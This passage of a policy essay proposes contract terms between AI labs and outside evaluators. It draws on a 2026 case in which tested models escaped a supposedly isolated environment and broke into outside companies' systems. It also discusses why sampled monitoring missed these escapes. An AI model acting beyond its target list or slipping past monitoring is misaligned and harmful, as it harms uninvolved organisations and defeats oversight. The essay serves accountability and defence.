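Accounts of the 2026 tests differ on whether the models should have had internet access. OpenAI described its tests at Irregular as "intended to be isolated from the internet", in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted. But a source told Sabin that such evaluations typically had internet access, and that the labs and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A schedule of checks would have made them settle whether to allow access before a test began.

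> *Illustrative clause 1.* The schedule names one party to carry out each check and the other to confirm it. No test starts until both have signed.

| Check | Who does it | How the other party confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Close every route to the internet | Evaluator | The lab tries to reach its own server from inside the environment |
| State the targets and limits in the prompt | Lab | The evaluator compares the prompt with the actual network |
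| Search for real owners of invented names | Evaluator | The lab repeats the search on the day of the test |
| Stop a run that leaves its targets | Evaluator | The lab triggers a false alarm without warning |
| Read the network log within one working day | Evaluator | The lab searches the transcripts of the same runs |

Most of these checks resemble the practices that Anthropic asked of its partners in August, but Anthropic didn't say which party should do several of them. The extra work should fit into a two- or three-day test, since trying to reach a server takes minutes.

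A checklist covers only the failures that its writers anticipated. It would not have stopped OpenAI's models from escaping through an unknown flaw before they attacked Hugging Face. It also gives a victim's lawyer a signed record of which steps each party skipped, so on its own it makes reporting a failure more expensive.

### Logs that both sides can read

> *Illustrative clause 2.* Each party keeps its transcripts and network logs for two years and shows them to the other within one working day of a request. An independent reviewer tests the monitoring every three months.

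The 2026 case supports this term most directly, because Anthropic found the break-ins by searching transcripts and didn't need anyone to admit to them. Construction alliances open their project records to all partners for similar reasons.

The reviewer should do more than read a random sample of runs. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search contained a break-in, so a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one, and a 50% chance would have required more than 15,000. A better test would be to plant a harmless escape and see whether anyone notices.

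Suspicious behaviour is normal in a hacking test, so it doesn't reliably show that something has gone wrong. Monitoring is easier in a sealed network, because any connection to an outside address, other than the link to the model itself, is a fault whatever the model was trying to do.

Two years is modest compared with the EU's voluntary code. Labs that sign it keep incident reports for at least five years and detailed safety records for at least ten, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

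The main difficulty is secrecy, since a transcript can reveal how an unreleased model reasons. Irregular wrote that companies should share transcripts under a "carefully tailored framework set up ahead of time", which is a good reason to put the rules in the contract. If the lab keeps no transcripts, the evaluator could leave an encrypted copy with the reviewer.

### Prompt notice that admits nothing

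> *Illustrative clause 3.* If a party learns that a model has acted on a system outside the written target list, or would have learned this had it done its checks, it must tell the other party within 24 hours and the system's owner within 72 hours. The notice contains facts and no admission of fault. Neither party needs the other's consent to send it.

The words "would have learned" remove the advantage of leaving the logs unread, much as the American aviation rule does for pilots. The clause refers to a target list instead of a network boundary, so it also covers a test that deliberately allows internet access, like the one at the AI Security Institute.

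The NEC construction contracts separate warnings from blame. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, may face reporting duties based on a similar idea. In *Draft proposal for overhauling the CCADB Incident Reporting Requirements*, the GitHub user aarongable wrote that it "can be okay" when things go wrong, but that a company should still formally document the root cause.

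The promise about admissions binds only the lab and the evaluator. The owner of the system can still use the notice in court, and an insurer may object to it. The lab and the evaluator could ask their insurers to approve a short template in advance, limited to times, addresses and the model's actions. The template would also keep early, possibly mistaken theories about the cause out of the first notice.

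### Permission to warn other clients

> *Illustrative clause 4.* Either party may tell anyone exposed to the same fault what it is, when it was present and how to check for it. The warning must not reveal the other party's models or results.

United's warning about the approach to Dulles never reached TWA. Irregular did warn its other clients in July, so whatever its contracts contained, they didn't prevent it from doing so. An evaluator with stricter confidentiality terms might hesitate to give such a warning.

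Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* similarly lets the nonprofit evaluator tell other developers about a security flaw if it believes their AI systems may have it too. But the policy allows for binding agreements with a lab that prevent Transluce from following it, so the permission needs to be in the contract. The policy deals with flaws in AI systems, so the contract would need separate wording to cover a leaking test environment.

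Securities law is probably not a serious obstacle for a listed lab. Jenner & Block's *The SEC's Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* quotes a 2024 statement by an SEC official that the agency's incident-reporting rule doesn't forbid private discussions with other parties. Companies must still follow separate rules against giving selected investors important information before the public gets it.

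A lab gains little by granting this permission, because the warnings go mostly to its competitors, but it benefits when those competitors grant the same permission. The clause is therefore more likely to spread through a shared standard than through separate negotiations.

Permission to warn customers may also be too weak, because an evaluator that uses it reveals its mistake to all of them at once and risks the loss of business it fears most. The contract should require the warning when the fault could still be harming people.

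### Less to pay after prompt notice

> *Illustrative clause 5.* A party that gave notice on time owes the other at most $100,000 for any one fault.

> *Illustrative clause 6.* Clause 5 does not protect a party that hid a fault, altered records, or ran a test knowing that a check had failed.

Like the EPA's discount, the cap applies only to a company that reports. The evaluator still owes something, which gives it a reason to do the checks. If an unreported failure is unlikely to be discovered, there may be no amount that encourages both care and reporting, in which case the lab has to rely on the logs.

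The cap applies per fault, and notice is due for each system a model enters, so an evaluator saves nothing by describing several break-ins as one incident.

No study has tested a conditional cap between two companies. Evidence from other fields concerns regulators' penalties or people's jobs, and suggests that relief works best when discovery is already likely.

### Money for people outside the contract

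> *Illustrative clause 7.* The lab pays an outsider's proven losses from a test, up to $3 million, without requiring proof of fault. It may recover the evaluator's share, subject to clauses 5 and 6. The outsider may still sue for more.

If the freight company from the earlier example lost $2 million, the lab would pay it the full amount. The lab would then recover up to $100,000 from an evaluator that gave prompt notice, and could try to recover much more from one that hid the break-in. The lab pays first because it can usually afford to, and because the victim shouldn't have to wait while the lab and the evaluator argue over who was responsible for the open port.

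A shared fund would be harder to finance from test fees. A 2% levy on a $500,000 contract raises $10,000 a year, so it would take 200 such contracts to cover one loss as large as the freight company's. Labs would have to contribute far more than that, or several labs and evaluators could buy insurance together.

The victims of a failed test, unlike the patients at Michigan's hospital, may not know they were harmed, so clause 7 gives the lab a new reason to stay silent. Clause 3 therefore lets the evaluator contact victims without the lab's consent. Before signing, the lab would also need its insurer to agree to payments without proof of fault.

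### A publication date without a veto

> *Illustrative clause 8.* The parties publish a report within 30 days of the first notice. If they can't agree on a text, either may publish its own. They may remove only details that would help an attacker or identify a victim.

Thirty days is a compromise. The AI Security Institute needed one week, and Transluce generally allows developers up to 60 days after telling them about a security flaw in a public system. An independent reviewer could extend the deadline once if publication would expose an unrepaired weakness.

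The contract should also specify what a report contains, or a company could meet the deadline with a report that only offers reassurance. Woodward complained to The Record that Irregular's account had no dates, no named owners for the repairs and no criteria for checking them. A useful report would include all three, and the number of incidents and affected organisations.

Labs are likely to resist the limits on redaction. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets. A person with knowledge of past dealings said that the information a lab considers a crucial secret can overlap with the information readers need to judge a model's risk. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows redaction to protect intellectual property.

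A report on a break-in can probably do without that ground. Readers need to know when the network was open and what the model did, and neither requires details of the model's design. Anthropic described one of its three models in July only as "an internal research test model", and the account was still usable. The ground would be harder to do without in an assessment of a model's general abilities.

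A fixed date has drawbacks too. It could lead to more reports that are wrong about the cause, as Anthropic's first one partly was. A company that would have published in six days may also take up to 30 instead.

### No punishment for reporting

> *Illustrative clause 9.* A party may not end or reduce the work because the other reported a fault. It may pause the affected tests until the other repairs the fault, and may end the contract for conduct listed in clause 6.

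An evaluator may fear losing a client more than paying damages, and a lab that buys tests a few days at a time can stop ordering them. Clause 9 therefore needs a minimum purchase commitment. For example, a lab that bought $250,000 of tests in the previous six months could promise to buy at least $200,000 in the next six.

That would also protect an honest but incompetent evaluator, so the lab should be able to leave if the evaluator doesn't make the agreed repairs or the same fault occurs again. A lab that wants to punish an evaluator for a report can still usually find another explanation for choosing a different supplier. Aviation's rules restrain employers and clients from punishing individual staff, but there seems to be no good evidence on whether a similar promise between companies works.

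### Who decides what was reckless?

Since money depends on the answer, neither the lab nor the evaluator should decide, and a court could take years.

Clause 6 is meant to leave little room for dispute, since whether somebody changed a log or started a test after a failed check is mostly a question of fact. A general exception for "gross negligence" would cover more bad conduct, but it would invite disputes like the one between Intelsat and Martin Marietta over their lost satellite. The narrower wording will occasionally protect someone who did something appalling that the drafters didn't foresee.

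The parties could name an adjudicator for the remaining disputes when they sign the contract, before either knows which side of a dispute it will be on. The adjudicator might have 14 days to rule, and the evaluator would keep its protection unless the lab proved its case. The two sides should share the fee equally. A suitable person could be hard to find, because few people understand these tests and many of them have worked for a lab or an evaluator.

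### Should a neutral body receive the reports?

Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center. Researchers would send it standard reports with timestamps and instructions for reproducing a flaw, and the center would pass the reports to every company affected. The center is meant for flaws in AI systems, but it could also handle faults in test environments.

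Such a body would be more useful to a lab and an evaluator than a private email. Its timestamp would prove that a notice was prompt. It could recognise that two evaluators had the same fault even if neither knew about the other. It could also hold a short incident notice and release it on the publication date if both companies had stopped responding.

Existing public trackers can't do this, because they depend on what companies or journalists have already disclosed. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, dates the break-ins to between April and July. It omits the one from January, which Anthropic hadn't yet disclosed.

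Reporting to a neutral recipient makes the most sense for leaks that harmed nobody. The recipient could remove the names and tell other evaluators what to check, as NASA does for airlines.

Reporting incidents with victims raises more problems, because a court could order the body that receives the reports to hand over its files, and a collection of unrepaired weaknesses would attract attackers. The body should therefore receive a brief factual notice, not the full transcripts. Its funding shouldn't come mainly from one lab, and it shouldn't have the power to fine anyone. Reporting to it shouldn't replace telling the victim.

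### Victims who don't want to be named

A company hacked by an AI model may not want its customers or other hackers to find out. In July Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations. A victim should be able to stay anonymous in the report but not to keep the incident secret, since others may be exposed to the same fault.

Removing the victim's name may not be enough to hide its identity. Publishing the name of Irregular's invented company, for example, would have identified the real one. An unusual combination of industry, date and stolen data could also identify a victim. The victim should see the draft and have perhaps five days to point out such clues. If it objects to every detail, the report could state only that one more organisation was affected and asked for privacy.

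The victim should still get the full record of what the model did on its systems. It may have a duty to notify customers or regulators, and it can't work out what to tell them from a redacted summary.

A lab could also use the victim's privacy as an excuse to avoid disclosure. It could offer generous compensation in return for a promise never to discuss the break-in, then cite the victim's wishes as its reason for saying nothing. The contract should forbid the lab and the evaluator from making compensation conditional on silence about the facts.

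### How can a small evaluator get these terms?

An evaluator with two or three large customers isn't in a good position to make nine demands of a lab. New evaluators may have the least leverage. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but keeps a right to approve reports by new ones while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

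A common standard would help because evaluators could cite the industry's usual terms instead of asking for a favour. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is a good place to start, since it already requires evaluators to have a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, has adopted AEF-1 and published its own reports on some models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5. AEF-1 would need added terms on victims, shared faults and payment. Evaluators should take legal advice before jointly refusing to work on other terms, because competition law can restrict such agreements.

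Evaluators can also use the labs' public promises as leverage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later, Reuters reported. An evaluator could ask for a clause that repeats the lab's words.

If the testing contractor can't get every term, it should probably start with the check schedule, prompt notice and permission to warn others. The lab gives up little by agreeing to these and may want them anyway. The minimum purchase and the publication date will be harder to get.

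To protect their secrets, labs have been considering barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This could make matters worse, because the evaluator would depend more on a single customer and shared faults would be harder to spot. Irregular could warn the other labs in July only because it worked for all of them.

### The 2026 case under these terms

Some of these terms may already have been in Irregular's contracts, so a replay can show only what the package would have required. The dates also hold only if the companies would have complied with the package.

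| Stage | What happened | Under the package |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the January break-in | August | The next working day, if the reader recognised it |
| Anthropic tells Irregular | Three days after identifying the first incidents | One day |
| Irregular tells OpenAI | Two days later | Little change |
| Anthropic contacts its victims | Three days after identifying the incidents | No change |
| Anthropic and OpenAI publish | Within about a week of learning | No change |
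| Google's case becomes public | September 18 | By about August 28 |

A check before the first test could have made the greatest difference. If Anthropic had tried to reach its own server from inside the environment while the connection was open, it would have found the connection and could have closed it before the models used it to attack anyone.

If that check had failed, the network logs were the next chance to catch the problem. Reading them daily might have cut the time to discovery from months to days, but only if somebody was looking for outside connections. If the staff believed internet access was normal, they would have learned little from a list of those connections. Anthropic missed the January runs even when it was searching for this kind of problem.

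Under the notice clauses, victims would have heard only a couple of days sooner. Google's victims may be an exception, because the date they heard isn't public.

Publication would have changed mainly for Google. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google felt the break-ins did not require public disclosure, so investigation alone probably doesn't explain the seven weeks. A fixed date would have removed Google's choice over disclosure, but Transluce's 60 days would have been too long, ending in late September, after Google had confirmed the story. A lab that sees no need to disclose such incidents is also unlikely to sign clause 8.

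In August, Irregular could have stated how many labs and organisations the fault affected, without waiting for each client to speak. Readers would then have known about the fourth lab.

The package would not have made the models less reckless or restored the deleted records, and Anthropic would still have needed weeks of experiments to correct its first explanation.

### The case for keeping ordinary fault liability

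A simpler alternative to the nine clauses is to make whoever carelessly causes the damage pay for it. An open network path is easy to find and close, and the evaluator is usually the party best able to do so. If it has to pay for everything a model breaks, it has a strong reason to look for such paths. Clause 5 weakens that incentive in the hope of more disclosure, which may not follow. American doctors face more lawsuits than Canadian ones but seem about as open about their errors, and Barwon Water's contractors hid their faults despite the no-blame alliance around them.

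Lawsuits can also bring out facts that no voluntary report would include. A court can order a company to produce its emails and make its engineers testify under oath, whereas under clause 8 two companies write the account of their own mistake. Judgments are public, and over time everyone in the industry learns from them what reasonable care requires.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that only the lab and the evaluator can normally enforce their contract. If both prefer to say nothing, they can ignore the publication date. The package might then do little except reduce what the evaluator owes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a New York City law requiring audits of hiring software, which seems to have been too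 narrow to change much.

These are good arguments about preventing harm and compensating victims who know what happened to them. They are weaker for hidden failures, because a company that hasn't noticed a break-in can't sue over it. Litigation is also slow, as it was after the Macondo blowout, and meanwhile an open test environment can harm someone new every day.

The contract can partly solve the enforcement problem by giving harmed outsiders the right to enforce clauses 3 and 7 themselves, which many legal systems allow. A neutral body that already holds the first notice can also publish it on time. Neither measure helps if the two companies never send a notice, and in that case they lose nothing by having signed. Ordinary liability has the same weakness because it depends on somebody finding out.

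The two approaches conflict less than they appear to, because the package leaves the victim's right to sue intact and only clause 5 reduces what anyone owes. A lab that distrusts waivers could delete that clause and keep the rest.

Whether a lab should give up part of its claim against the evaluator in exchange for disclosure depends largely on who holds the records. If the lab has the transcripts and searches them, it can find a break-in without the evaluator's help, so it can keep the evaluator fully liable, which gives the evaluator a reason to be careful. If the evaluator has the only copy, the lab depends on being told, and giving up part of its claim may be reasonable.
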